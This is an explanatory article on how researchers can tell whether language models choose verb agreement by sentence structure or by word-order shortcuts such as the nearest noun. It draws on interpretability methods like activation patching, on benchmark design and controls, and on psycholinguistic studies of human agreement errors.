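# How to Tell Structural Rules from Nearest-Noun Shortcuts in Language Model Syntax

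## Agreement, sentence structure and circuits

English present-tense verbs agree in number with their subject, as in "the guard is" and "the guards are". After "The guard near the doctors", the correct verb is "is" because the subject is the singular "guard", even though the plural "doctors" is right next to the verb. Language models, programs that compute a probability for every possible next word, usually get such sentences right. In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, whose test materials include this example, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) measured 94.8% accuracy for Pythia-1b, an openly released model with about a billion parameters. They counted a pair of sentences as correct only if the model favored the right verb for both the singular and the plural subject.

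A model could produce the correct "is" in several ways. It could locate the subject and its main noun, copy the number of the first noun in the sentence without identifying a subject, or always favor singular verbs. Yao and colleagues found that the Pythia models favored singular verbs early in training, whatever the subject was. Of the simple procedures one might suspect, this sentence rules out only copying the number of the closest noun, which would give "are". Researchers who find the parts of a model that handle grammar therefore still have to work out what procedure those parts carry out.

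### Phrases, heads and subjects

Linguists treat a sentence as nested groups of words. A group that behaves as a unit is a *phrase*. "The guard near the doctors" is a noun phrase, and a single pronoun can replace all five words ("She is asleep"). Its *head noun* is "guard", the noun that the rest of the phrase describes and that gives the phrase its number. The *subject* of a clause is the noun phrase that combines with the verb to make the clause complete. "Near the doctors" is a *prepositional phrase*, a preposition followed by a noun phrase, and it narrows down which guard the speaker means. A *relative clause* can also do this, but it contains a verb, as in "The guard that liked the doctors" or "The guard that the doctors liked", where the relative clause begins at "that".

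A *syntax tree* displays the nesting:

```
sentence
├── noun phrase (the subject)
│   ├── the
│   ├── guard                 <- head noun
│   └── prepositional phrase
│       ├── near
│       └── noun phrase
│           ├── the
│           └── doctors
└── verb phrase
    ├── is
    └── asleep
```

From the top of this tree, it takes two steps down to reach "guard" and four to reach "doctors". Although "doctors" is next to the verb in the sentence, "guard" is closer in the tree. The brain-imaging study *Differential networks for processing structural dependencies in human language* (Umejima, Nakamura and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the same mismatch with "The bombing of the cities was criminal". If English verbs agreed with the nearest noun, speakers would say "The bombing of the cities were criminal", which is ungrammatical. Word order is also an unreliable guide to meaning. The review article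 *Syntax* (2014) compares "Anson bit Lilly" with "Lilly was bitten". Lilly is the one bitten in both sentences, but her name comes after the verb in the first and before it in the second.

### Three rules for choosing the verb

Under the *structural rule*, which many papers call the hierarchical rule, the verb takes the number of the head noun of its subject. Under the *nearest-noun rule*, it takes the number of the last noun before it. Under the *first-noun rule*, it takes the number of the first noun in the sentence. "Subject" and "head" are positions in a tree, so applying the structural rule requires a tree or something equivalent. The nearest-noun and first-noun rules are *linear rules*, which require only knowing which words are nouns, what number they have and in what order they come.

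| Beginning of the sentence | Structural rule | Nearest-noun rule | First-noun rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| The guard | is | is | is |
| The guard near the doctor | is | is | is |
| The guard near the doctors | is | are | is |
| The guards near the doctor | are | is | are |

In "The guard near the doctors", "doctors" is an *attractor*, a noun that is not the subject's head, differs from the head in number, and may lead a model to choose the wrong verb form. Sentences are *ambiguous data* when competing rules predict the same verb form and *disambiguating sentences* when the rules predict different forms. Whether a sentence disambiguates depends on the rules being compared. An attractor between the subject's head and the verb distinguishes the structural rule from the nearest-noun rule, but not from the first-noun rule. Ruling out the first-noun rule requires a different design, such as placing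 a noun before the subject ("At the office, the guards...").

A learner who encountered only sentences like "The guard" and "The guard near the doctor" could adopt any of the three rules. The linguist Noam Chomsky raised this problem about children, using questions instead of agreement. English turns "The dog is hungry" into a question by moving "is" to the front. "The dog that is in the corner is hungry" contains "is" twice. Moving the first gives "Is the dog that in the corner is hungry?", which is not English; speakers move the one that belongs to the main clause. Chomsky called this property *structure dependence*. According to *Syntactic Complexity Phenomena Are Better Explained Without Empty Elements Mediating Long‐Distance Dependencies* (2025), which disputes the argument, Chomsky reasoned that a child would need to hear complex questions like this to learn which "is" moves, but such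 questions are so rare that the child may never hear one. He supposed that people nonetheless never make the error, and concluded that structure dependence must be innate. Crain and Nakayama (1987), in *Structure Dependence in Grammar Formation*, tested the proposal by eliciting yes/no questions from thirty children aged three to five. The same question arises for language models, which learn from text without being given a grammar, but researchers can also inspect and alter a model's internal workings.

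### The parts of a language model

Nearly all current language models use a design called the transformer, which *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes in detail. A transformer splits its input into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and holds a list of numbers (a vector) for each token's position. A stack of *layers* (16 in Pythia-1b) then revises these vectors.

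Each layer adds to the vectors in two ways. An *attention head* assigns a weight to the current position and each earlier one, combines information from them in those proportions, and adds the result to the vector at the current position. Each *MLP neuron* responds to some pattern in the vector at a single position and adds a contribution to that vector, which is larger when the response is stronger. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and turns these scores into next-token probabilities.

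Given "The guard near the doctors", the model computes the probabilities of "is" and "are" at the position of "doctors". The grammatical number of "doctors" is already available there, so a nearest-noun mechanism could in principle use MLP neurons alone. The number of "guard" is first available three positions earlier, and only attention heads can move it to "doctors". If a head does move it, that rules out a pure nearest-noun mechanism for that sentence. The structural and first-noun rules both remain possible, since each needs the number of "guard".

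### Patching, ablation and circuits

To find such a head, researchers start from a *minimal pair*, two sentences that differ in one controlled respect: "The guard near the doctors" and "The guards near the doctors". They also need a measure of the model's preference. The *agreement gap* is the log probability of the correct verb form minus that of the wrong form. For the singular sentence,

agreement gap = log p(is) − log p(are).

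A positive gap means the model gives the correct verb a higher probability than the incorrect one, and a gap of zero means the two are equally likely. Across 192 pairs with a prepositional phrase, Yao and colleagues measured an average gap of 3.48 in the fully trained Pythia-1b, which corresponds to odds of roughly 32 to 1 for the correct form. When they gave the model the other sentence of each pair and subtracted in the same order, the value was −3.48.

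*Activation patching* replaces a component's activity on one sentence with its activity on the other. For an attention head it goes as follows:

1. Run the model on "The guards near the doctors" and save the head's output at the last position.
2. Run the model on "The guard near the doctors". When the computation reaches that head, overwrite its output with the saved one.
3. Let the remaining layers compute as usual from the altered state, and measure log p(is) − log p(are) again.

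If the head plays no part in agreement, the gap stays near 3.48. If it carries all the relevant information about the difference between the two sentences, the gap falls to about −3.48, as if the prompt had contained "guards" instead of "guard". For one head in Pythia-1b, Yao and colleagues found an average gap of −1.25, which is 68% of the way to −3.48. The model now tended to favor the verb that suited the other sentence, even though the prompt still had its original subject. Patching can also run in the opposite direction. *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* (2026) inserts head outputs from a "clean" prompt into the run on a "corrupted" one and measures how much of the original contrast between verb forms returns.

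*Ablation* removes a component's contribution instead of swapping it. The crudest method sets the component's output to zero, but Ferrando and colleagues warn that this can push the network into states it never reaches on real text, which makes the damage hard to interpret. A common alternative sets the output to its average over many sentences, which keeps it in a normal range while removing whatever was specific to the current sentence. When Yao and colleagues did this to the same head, the gap shrank by 67%, from 3.48 to 1.15. The model still favored the correct verb, so some of the number information must have traveled by other routes.

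A *circuit* is a small set of components that accounts for a behavior on a given set of inputs. According to Yao and colleagues, an agreement circuit must at least recognize and store the subject's number, carry it to the position where the model predicts the verb, and raise the probability of the matching form. In every pair used for the figures above, the noun whose number changed was both the head of the subject and the first noun in the sentence. The patch shows that the attention head carries that noun's number, but it cannot show whether the model selected the noun because it heads the subject or because it came first.

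One task in the benchmark of *Beyond Patching* (2026) uses a simpler pair, "The author" and "The authors", to isolate the choice between "is" and "are" with no other noun that could control the verb. All three rules give the same answer on such a pair, so a circuit found with it could implement any of them. Ferrando and colleagues note more generally that the search depends on input templates and contrasting sentences that someone has to design first. They add that later components sometimes compensate for an intervention, which can make an important component appear to have no effect.

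### Structural behavior and structural computation

Discussions of grammar in language models often merge two claims. One, about behavior, is that the model's answers follow the structural rule. The other, about computation, is that the model chooses the verb using an internal representation of sentence structure that marks which noun heads which phrase. Jumelet (2024), in *Finding Structure in Language Models*, separates these claims using a scheme from cognitive science that distinguishes what a system does from how it does it, and observes that tests of a model's predictions inform us only about what it does. *On the Emergence of Syntax by Means of Local Interaction* (2026) includes the same distinction in its definition of syntactic processing. Two of its criteria concern the relation between inputs and outputs, and a third requires that some internal organization produce the correct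 outputs.

It is easy to write a rule that produces structural behavior without computing any structure. One such rule skips every noun that follows a preposition plus "the", then agrees with the last noun that remains. It gives "is" for "The guard near the doctors" and "are" for "The guards near the doctor". It also gives "are" for "At the office, the guards near the doctor", where both the nearest-noun and the first-noun rule fail. The rule does not group words into phrases or identify a subject. It fails on "The guard that liked the doctors", where "doctors" follows a verb, but an extra condition about nouns after verbs fixes this. "The guard that the doctors liked" then requires another condition. With enough conditions, the rule would match the structural rule on every sentence of any finite test, but it would still fail at some depth of nesting that its conditions did not cover, whereas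 the structural rule applies at any depth. Success on unfamiliar constructions is therefore stronger evidence of a structural rule than more success on familiar ones, though it is still evidence about behavior rather than computation.

Errors are just as hard to interpret. *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics* (2025) notes that models do worse when an attractor intervenes, which may mean they rely on surface heuristics instead of a general agreement rule. The errors Yao and colleagues found in the fully trained Pythia-1b fit this pattern, since they came from sentences with a second noun of the opposite number. But a nearby plural noun could influence the verb even if the model built the right structure, and people have trouble with the same sentences. *On the Emergence of Syntax by Means of Local Interaction* holds that odd behavior at the limits of a system's ability does not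 show that it lacks syntactic processing.

Evidence that a model computes sentence structure has to come from inside the model, but not all internal evidence is sufficient. A *probe*, a simple model trained to read a property from a network's activity, can recover information that the network never uses, as Ferrando and colleagues and Jumelet caution. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) reports that models hold an internal boundary between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, but notes that nobody has yet tied that boundary to representations of syntactic structure. A more direct test would change the model's representation of a sentence's structure without changing the words, then check whether the model's choice of verb changes accordingly.

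There is no agreement on how consistent the result would have to be. *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions* (2025), which studied a different family of sentences, found that the effects of its interventions carried over only imperfectly from one construction to another. That could mean the model has a noisy version of a human rule. The paper offers another possible reading, that the categories are also fuzzy in people, because nearly all syntactic theories allow numerous exceptions and human speakers vary and make mistakes. A standard that accepted only perfectly uniform mechanisms might therefore exclude human grammar too.

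## Sentence designs that separate structural rules from word-order rules

The structural rule needs to be compared with more than the nearest-noun and first-noun rules, because a linear rule that fails on one disambiguating sentence can often pass after a small change. For example, the first-noun rule fails when a phrase such as "At the office" comes before the subject. A version that ignores nouns introduced by a preposition, such as "office", and agrees with the first remaining noun handles these sentences correctly.

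### Testing rules against sentences

The table gives the verb that each rule predicts for five sentence beginnings.

| Beginning of the sentence | Structural rule | Nearest-noun rule | First-noun rule | First noun not introduced by a preposition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The guard near the doctors __ | is | are | is | is |
| At the offices, the guard near the clerk __ | is | is | are | is |
| The guard that the doctors __ | are | are | is | is |
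| The guard's brothers __ | are | are | is | is |
| The guard said the doctors near the clerk __ | are | is | is | is |

In the third row, "The guard that the doctors are avoiding", the next verb belongs to the relative clause, so its subject is "the doctors". In the fourth, "guard's" only marks whose brothers they are, and "brothers" is the head. The two first-noun rules predict the wrong verb form in both rows, but the nearest-noun rule predicts the right one. In the last row, "said" introduces a new clause with its own subject, "the doctors near the clerk". Its head, "doctors", is neither the first noun nor the nearest one, and this is the only row where the structural rule's prediction differs from those of all three other rules.

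A model that always chose "are" would also pass the last row, so the test also needs the version with singular and plural swapped, "The guards said the doctor near the clerks __", where the structural rule predicts "is" and the others predict "are". The verb "said" has the same form after "guard" and "guards", so it doesn't indicate number. But it makes a past-tense continuation likely, which is a reason to compare "was" with "were" as well.

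All five rows are consistent with the rule from the previous section that skips nouns after prepositions and agrees with the *last* remaining noun. Making the rule also skip nouns after verbs would handle "The guard that liked the doctors", but it would then fail the last row of the table, where "doctors" follows "said". To get both right, the rule would have to treat "said" and "liked" differently. Sentences like these only exclude rules that someone has already thought of.

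Widely used tests often omit the sentence designs needed to separate structural rules from word-order rules. The benchmark *BLiMP* (Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues, 2019) contains 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs, with one acceptable and one unacceptable sentence in each pair. Six sets concern subject-verb agreement. *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (Vázquez Martínez, Heuser and colleagues, 2023) points out that four of the six place the subject directly before the verb. The other two insert a noun between them, but the subject is always the first noun, so the first-noun rule would pass all six.

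McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2020), in *Does syntax need to grow on trees?*, tested whether networks turn "Your zebras that don't dance do chuckle" into a question by moving "do", which belongs to the main clause, or "don't", which comes first. They scored only the first word of the question, so they left out sentences with two identical auxiliaries (helping verbs such as "do"), for which both rules produce the same first word. They also left out sentences with one singular and one plural auxiliary. In a sentence like "My yaks that the zebra doesn't see do read", a network could choose "do" because it matches the plural "yaks", without working out which clause it belongs to. Finally, they varied the position of the main auxiliary so that a network could not find it by counting words. Their agreement task had a gap of the kind Vázquez Martínez and colleagues describe. In its example, "my zebra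 by the yaks swam", the subject is not the noun nearest the verb, but it is the first noun, so the example doesn't separate the structural rule from a first-noun rule.

### What an average hides

Suppose a test set contains equal numbers of these four kinds of sentence:

| Beginning of the sentence | Correct verb | Nearest-noun rule | Always "is" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The guard near the doctor __ | is | right | right |
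| The guards near the doctors __ | are | right | wrong |
| The guard near the doctors __ | is | wrong | right |
| The guards near the doctor __ | are | wrong | wrong |

On a balanced set of sentences, the nearest-noun rule scores 100% when the two nouns match in number, 0% when they differ, and 50% overall. A model that always answers "is" also scores 50%, as does one that guesses at random, so you can't tell from the average whether a model applies the wrong rule perfectly or has learned nothing about agreement. On an unbalanced set, the average can be misleadingly high. If the nouns matched in nine sentences out of ten, the nearest-noun rule would score 90%.

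Vázquez Martínez and colleagues list BLiMP scores for BabyBERTa, a small model trained on speech to children. The model averaged about 55% over the six agreement sets, slightly above the 50% expected from guessing. It scored between 60% and 69% on the four sets where the subject is next to the verb, but 29% and 36% on the two where a noun of the opposite number comes between them. Scores that far below 50% mean that something was systematically pulling the model toward the wrong verb.

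Yao and colleagues used stricter scoring, which removes some of the ambiguity. A pair counts as correct only if the model chooses the right verb for both the singular and the plural subject. The nearest-noun rule gives both members the same verb, so its score falls from 50% to 0%. Always answering "is" also falls to 0%, and random guessing falls to 25%. The first-noun rule still scores 100% if every sentence begins with its subject.

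### Varying every noun independently

Accuracy measures only which verb the model preferred, so it misses cases where a noun weakened that preference without reversing it. A *factorial design* can detect these cases because it tests every combination of singular and plural nouns and estimates how much each noun contributes to the preference.

The last row of the table above is a good frame for this because its three nouns have different roles. "The guard(s) said the doctor(s) near the clerk(s) __" has eight versions. The agreement gap subtracts the wrong verb from the correct one, so the order of subtraction changes with the subject. For the regression, the order has to stay fixed:

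D = log p(is) − log p(are).

A positive D means that the model prefers "is". Let F, S and N stand for the first noun, the subject's head and the nearest noun, with a value of +1 for singular and −1 for plural. The regression is

D = b₀ + b_F·F + b_S·S + b_N·N.

If a model followed the structural rule exactly, b_S would be positive and the other coefficients would be zero. If it followed the nearest-noun rule, only b_N would be positive. If it followed either version of the first-noun rule, only b_F would be positive, because no preposition introduces "guard". A constant preference for "is" would appear in b₀.

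The following values of D are invented to show the calculation:

| First noun | Subject's head | Nearest noun | D | Model's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| guard | doctor | clerk | 2.7 | is, correct |
| guard | doctor | clerks | 1.3 | is, correct |
| guard | doctors | clerk | 0.3 | is, wrong |
| guard | doctors | clerks | −1.1 | are, correct |
| guards | doctor | clerk | 2.1 | is, correct |
| guards | doctor | clerks | 0.7 | is, correct |
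| guards | doctors | clerk | −0.3 | are, correct |
| guards | doctors | clerks | −1.7 | are, correct |

D averages 1.7 over the four sentences with a singular subject and −0.7 over the four with a plural one. Half the difference is b_S = 1.2. The same calculation for the other nouns gives b_N = 0.7 and b_F = 0.3, and the average of all eight values is b₀ = 0.5.

This imaginary model makes one error, on "The guard said the doctors near the clerk __". Testing only that sentence would suggest that the model does not follow the structural rule, and testing only its mirror image would suggest the opposite. In the regression, the other two nouns in both sentences favor the wrong verb with a combined strength of 1.0, which is less than the subject's 1.2. The general preference for "is" adds 0.5, which causes an error only when the correct verb is "are". The subject has the most influence, but the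 nearest noun has more than half as much.

Real data may need further terms. If the nearest noun matters more after a singular subject than after a plural one, the product S·N captures the difference. In an unbalanced set, where the three nouns usually have the same number, F, S and N rise and fall together, and the regression cannot separate their effects.

In this frame, the subject's head is always the second noun, so b_S would be just as large for a model that made the verb agree with the second noun. Fitting one regression to several frames, with the subject first in some and second or last in others, separates the two rules. Warstadt and colleagues recommend a factorial design for another part of grammar, the phrases that a question word cannot move out of. This design separately varies whether the sentence contains such a phrase and whether a word has moved out of it. If the two together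 lower acceptability by more than the sum of their separate effects, sentence length or complexity alone cannot explain the result.

### What each patching pair tests

Activation patching can only reveal components whose activity differs between the two sentences in a pair, so the choice of pair determines what a result can mean.

The usual pair changes the subject's number, as in "The guard near the doctors" and "The guards near the doctors". Patching with this pair shows what carries the number of "guard", but not how the model located that noun. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024), for example, describes a circuit for agreement across a relative clause in Pythia-70M, a much smaller relative of Pythia-1b. Some of its features (patterns of activity that respond to a recognizable property) detect the main subject's number and promote matching verbs. But when a sentence opens with its subject,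 a feature that detects the first noun's number would look the same.

This kind of pair is more informative in the frame with "said". Researchers can switch "guard", "doctors" and "clerk" between singular and plural, one at a time, and patch the same attention head each time. If the head passed on only the grammatical number of "doctors", it would be selecting a noun that none of the three linear rules in the table selects.

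A second design changes only the attractor's number, as in "The guard near the doctor" and "The guard near the doctors". The correct verb is "is" in both, so any effect on the predicted verb is interference. Patching then shows which components carry the attractor's number to the position where the model predicts the verb. A head that passes on the subject's number but not the attractor's must be selecting between them by structure or by position.

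Percentages can mislead here. Yao and colleagues report the effect of a patch as a share of the difference between the two unpatched sentences:

share = (gap before patching − gap after patching) / (gap before patching − gap on the other sentence).

The denominator is large when the subject's number changes. When only the attractor changes, the gap is nearly the same on both sentences if attractors barely affect the model. The denominator is then close to zero, which can turn a trivial effect into a very large percentage. The raw change in log probability is safer because it avoids this division.

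Neither of these designs changes the structure of the sentence. Replacing "near" with "that" does:

- The guard near the doctors __ (is)
- The guard that the doctors __ (are)

The two sentences have the same nouns, with the same numbers and in the same order, but the correct verb differs. A rule that considers only these properties must give both sentences the same verb, so it gets exactly one of them right. If patching a component from one sentence into the other switches the model's verb, that component carries information about which noun the verb should agree with, or the resulting choice of verb. The exception is the initial vector for "near" or "that", because replacing it amounts to replacing the word. The informative components come later in the computation, especially at "doctors", where the model predicts the verb.

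A local cue could still pass this test. A model might check the word before "the doctors", agree with "doctors" if that word is "that", and otherwise agree with the noun before it. This requires no phrases or subjects. More words in the same slot make the cue harder to sustain:

| Beginning of the sentence | Correct verb |
|---|---|
| The guard near the doctors __ | is |
| The guard watching the doctors __ | is |
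| The guard that the doctors __ | are |
| The guard said the doctors __ | are |

A rule that skips only nouns after prepositions fails on the second sentence, because "watching" is not a preposition. The "said" sentence requires a plural verb even though it lacks the word "that". If a component's activity, taken from either the "that" sentence or the "said" sentence, switches the verb in the "near" sentence, the component is not just registering the word "that". A model could still have memorized which words call for which noun. "The guard that liked the doctors __" helps test for this, because it contains "that" but takes "is". Adding adjectives before "doctors" would also make a cue based on exact distance fail.

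### Controls

A model can sometimes pick the correct verb from meaning instead of grammar. In "The dog near the trees barks", it might favor "barks" over "bark" because it has often seen "dog" with "barks", whether or not it has learned that verbs agree with their subjects. A nonsense version such as "The spoon near the ideas barks" removes the association. Chomsky's "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" is the classic example of a grammatical sentence that makes no sense. BLiMP's templates produce some implausible sentences by accident, such as "Sam ran around some glaciers". Warstadt and colleagues argue that this isn't a problem, since both sentences in a pair are equally implausible. Vázquez Martínez and colleagues reply that implausibility might interact with the grammatical contrast, and cite evidence that it affects people's judgments even when they choose between two sentences.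 The safest course is to test both sensible and nonsensical versions and compare the results.

Short word sequences can also be enough to identify the correct answer. A *5-gram model* predicts each word from the four before it, using counts from a large collection of text. It has no representation of phrases, so its score indicates how well local word patterns work on their own. Warstadt and colleagues trained one on 3.1 billion tokens of news text, and it scored 61.2% on BLiMP, where guessing gives 50%. It scored above 50% in nine of the twelve areas of grammar, including 79.5% on irregular verb forms, 70.0% on agreement between words like "this" and their nouns, and 60.3% on subject-verb agreement. The subject-verb average is also misleading. Vázquez Martínez and colleagues found that the 5-gram model came close to the neural models when the subject and verb were adjacent, but fell far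 below 50% when another noun came between them.

A low 5-gram score does not show that a test requires structure. Warstadt and colleagues concluded that local word patterns alone probably cannot solve BLiMP, and this seems right for the benchmark as a whole, but individual tests can still have shortcuts that a 5-gram model misses. One set in Zorro, a simpler benchmark with a child's vocabulary, tests agreement across a prepositional phrase. A 5-gram model that Vázquez Martínez and colleagues trained on speech to children scored exactly 50% on this set. They then wrote a rule that predicts a plural verb if the second word, which was the subject, ends in "s". This rule uses only word position and spelling, and it scored 98.4%.

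Their hand-written rules averaged 94% on Zorro and 84% on BLiMP, with a different rule for most sets. The BLiMP average is a poor guide to agreement, because the rules scored only between 50% and 56% on its two agreement sets with an intervening noun. The case against those sets rests on their observation that the subject always comes first. Newer benchmarks still report baselines of this kind. *BLiMPPI* (2026), which tests words such as "ever" in several languages, reports an average of 63.2% for its n-gram models.

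A general preference for one word can also look like knowledge of a rule. In two kinds of BLiMP test set, models choose between "that" and a question word such as "who" or "what". The correct choice is always "that" in the first kind and always the question word in the second. The 5-gram model scored 83% on the first and 18% on the second, roughly what it would score if it usually chose "that" regardless of the sentence. GPT-2, an early transformer model, scored 97% and 56%, so testing either model on only one kind of set would have been misleading.

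The corresponding bias for verbs is toward the singular. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Pythia-70m selects singular verbs by default and that features for plural nouns suppress this default. Most of the noun features in the study respond strongly to plurals and weakly to singulars. Patching activity from a plural sentence into a singular one may therefore add a signal, while the reverse may only remove one, so researchers should patch in both directions.

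Some researchers correct for word frequency by subtracting the log of each word's overall frequency from its log probability. *BLiMP-RO* (2026) notes that adjustments for frequency and length can change the results of minimal-pair tests. In the factorial design, a frequency correction subtracts the same amount, log freq(is) − log freq(are), from D in every sentence. This changes b₀ but not the coefficients of the three nouns. If "is" were about 1.65 times as frequent as "are", the correction would reduce the invented b₀ of 0.5 to zero and remove the imaginary model's one error.

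Another choice is whether to score the verb or the whole sentence. Warstadt and colleagues point out that "are numerous" is far more likely than "is numerous". A model could therefore give "The cats are numerous" a higher probability than "The cats is numerous" without preferring "are" after "The cats". Comparing the two verbs after the same beginning avoids this problem. The two methods gave similar results across BLiMP as a whole, but Transformer-XL, another early model, did much worse on subject-verb agreement with whole-sentence scoring.

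Finally, a mechanism that researchers find with one list of words may depend on those words. They can check this by testing it on held-out nouns and verbs, as Yao and colleagues did. Warstadt and colleagues suggest going further and using invented words, because good performance on familiar nouns could reflect facts learned about each one. Held-out constructions are a harder test. If a circuit found using prepositional phrases also explains sentences with "said", it is less likely to be a shortcut specific to prepositions. The new construction must still separate the structural rule from word-order rules. Switching from "The guard near the doctors" to "The guard that liked the doctors" would not rule out a first-noun rule, because the subject is the first noun in both.

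### The dispute over minimal pairs

Some researchers doubt that comparing two sentences measures grammatical ability. Leivada and colleagues argued in 2024 that people can judge a sentence without seeing an alternative, so a model that needs the comparison differs from people. They reasoned that if probability reflected grammar, some probability threshold should separate grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones.

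Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, reply that no such threshold should be expected. A sentence's probability depends on how likely anyone is to express its message as well as on its grammar. GPT-2, for instance, gives the ungrammatical "The moon emerge" a higher probability than the grammatical "The moons emerge", presumably because people more often write about one moon. Let m be the message, ε the small probability that a speaker makes a grammatical error, and A a factor that depends on the possible errors and the messages they could come from. Under their assumptions,

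log P(grammatical sentence) ≈ log P(m)

log P(ungrammatical sentence) ≈ log P(m) + log ε + log A.

Subtracting the second line from the first cancels log P(m) and leaves −log ε − log A. If A is similar from pair to pair, the difference mainly reflects grammar. Two unrelated sentences have different messages, so their log P(m) terms don't cancel.

The derivation predicts that the probabilities of the two sentences in a pair will rise and fall together, and that the probabilities of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences will overlap heavily when sentences are compared outside their pairs. Hu and colleagues confirmed both predictions with 280,000 pairs in English and Chinese, though they tested the second only in English. In that test, a randomly chosen grammatical sentence scored higher than a randomly chosen ungrammatical one at most 75% of the time, even after corrections for length and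 frequency, while the models were right on about 80% of the original pairs. A further prediction, that models and people will agree less as the two sentences in a pair differ more in meaning, held in English but not clearly in Chinese.

Vázquez Martínez and colleagues object more to the test sentences than to the comparison. Success on a benchmark is informative only if no shortcut can achieve it, and they showed that many test sets don't meet this condition. They recommend sentences from linguistics articles and a syntax textbook, which cover more constructions and come with ratings from many speakers. On pairs from this collection, a model that predicts each word from the previous two performed about as well as BabyBERTa. Hu and colleagues count this study among those whose loosely matched pairs may underestimate models. One of the sources contrasts a sentence about apples falling to a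 lower deck with "The submarine emerged an abrupt emergence", and the difference in message could easily outweigh the difference in grammar.

The two criticisms are compatible, since loose matching can hide knowledge that a model has and shortcuts can suggest knowledge that it lacks. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) treats the dispute as open and adopts minimal pairs as a working assumption. For agreement, comparing "is" with "are" after the same words largely addresses the concern about meaning. The concern about shortcuts remains, because Hu and colleagues' formula distinguishes only between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. A word-order rule that classified every test sentence correctly could produce the same probabilities as the structural rule.

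## Agreement errors in people and language models

Speakers of English sometimes say things like "The time for fun and games are over". In this kind of error, which psychologists call *attraction*, the verb takes the number of a noun that is not the head of its subject. Psychologists built experiments to provoke these errors because they show which nouns can influence the verb's number. Many of the sentences that researchers now give to language models come from those experiments.

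### Attraction in speech

Bock and Miller (1991), in *Broken Agreement*, played the beginnings of sentences to 40 students, who had to repeat each one quickly and complete it. Each beginning had versions with every combination of singular and plural nouns, such as "The key to the cabinet" and "The key to the cabinets". Longer versions added adjectives, as in "The key to the ornate Victorian cabinets". The 1,280 responses contained 737 correct verbs and 63 agreement errors. In the rest, speakers mostly chose a verb with only one form, such as "opened", or misremembered the beginning. The errors were distributed as follows:

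| Subject's head | Second noun | Errors, short version | Errors, long version |
|---|---|---|---|
| singular | plural | 25 | 25 |
| plural | singular | 3 | 4 |
| singular | singular | 0 | 2 |
| plural | plural | 0 | 4 |

Nearly all the errors occurred when the two nouns differed in number, so the second noun was interfering. Even then, speakers got only 17% of the verbs that showed number wrong, whereas following the nearest-noun rule would have made all of them wrong. That rule also predicts as many errors after "The keys to the cabinet" as after "The key to the cabinets", but 50 of the 57 errors with mismatched nouns followed a singular head and a plural second noun. A common explanation is that plural nouns carry a grammatical mark that singular nouns lack, and this mark can wrongly make the verb plural.

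Bock and Miller also tested whether speakers simply forgot the subject. Extra adjectives made people about three times as likely to make mistakes when repeating the beginning of the sentence, but no more likely to choose the wrong verb. Meaning did not explain the errors either. "The picture on the postcards" describes one picture that exists in many copies, while "The bridge to the islands" describes a single bridge, yet the two kinds of phrase produced 19 and 18 errors. In a second experiment, with 64 speakers, plural nouns for living things interfered about as much as plural nouns for inanimate things, even though living things are typical subjects.

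### Distance from the verb and distance in the tree

In all these sentences the interfering noun comes between the head and the verb. Vigliocco and Nicol (1998), in *Separating hierarchical relations and word order in language production*, moved the verb. Some participants completed "The helicopter for the flights" as a statement. Others turned it into a question, "Is the helicopter for the flights safe?", where the verb comes first and "helicopter" separates it from "flights". The two nouns have the same relation in the tree in both forms. Errors had a similar distribution in both, and Vigliocco and Nicol concluded that speakers work out agreement while building the structure of a sentence, before putting the words in order.

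In *Agreement and movement*, Franck, Lassi and colleagues (2006) studied attraction, the error in which a verb agrees with a noun other than the head of its subject. They found no attraction from nouns inside the subject in Italian sentences where the verb comes before the subject. In French, they found that an object moved to the front of the sentence could attract the verb even when it did not stand between the subject and the verb. Neither result fits a rule that the verb agrees with the noun just before it. They attribute attraction to both syntactic structure and word order.

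Franck, Vigliocco and Nicol (2002), in *Subject-verb agreement errors in French and English*, used subjects with three nouns. In "The threat to the presidents of the companies", "presidents" belongs to a phrase that modifies "threat", and "companies" belongs to a phrase that modifies "presidents". The last noun is therefore next to the verb but deepest in the tree. Forty English speakers and 56 French speakers completed beginnings of this kind, with these error rates:

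| English example | English errors | French errors |
|---|---|---|
| The threat to the president of the company | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| The threat to the president of the companies | 3.1% | 0.0% |
| The threat to the presidents of the company | 15.6% | 9.8% |
| The threat to the presidents of the companies | 13.1% | 4.5% |
| The threats to the presidents of the companies | 3.1% | 1.3% |
| The threats to the presidents of the company | 2.5% | 3.1% |
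| The threats to the president of the companies | 10.0% | 9.4% |
| The threats to the president of the company | 1.3% | 5.8% |

Making only the last noun differ from the head did not reliably change the error rate in either language, but making only the middle noun differ raised it sharply. The two bottom rows fit the nearest-noun rule especially poorly. The rule gives the right verb for "The threats to the president of the companies" and the wrong one for "The threats to the president of the company", but English speakers made far more errors on the first.

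Franck, Vigliocco and Nicol proposed that each noun's number passes upward through the tree toward the node that controls the verb. In their account, the head noun's number normally reaches that node, but occasionally another noun's number reaches it instead, and this happens less often when that noun is further from the node. They also had other people rate how plausible the phrases were and how easy they were to picture, and neither rating predicted the errors.

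In their design, the middle noun is both higher in the tree than the last noun and closer to the head in word order, so either factor could explain the errors. *Hierarchy and scope of planning in subject–verb agreement production* separated these two factors by varying which of the earlier nouns the final phrase modified. Errors depended on how many words separated the interfering noun from the head, and depth in the tree had no effect. On this view, nouns interfere when speakers plan them at about the same time as the head. The role of tree depth is still disputed, but both explanations concern distance from the head of the subject, and neither makes distance from the verb decisive.

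### Early tests of neural networks

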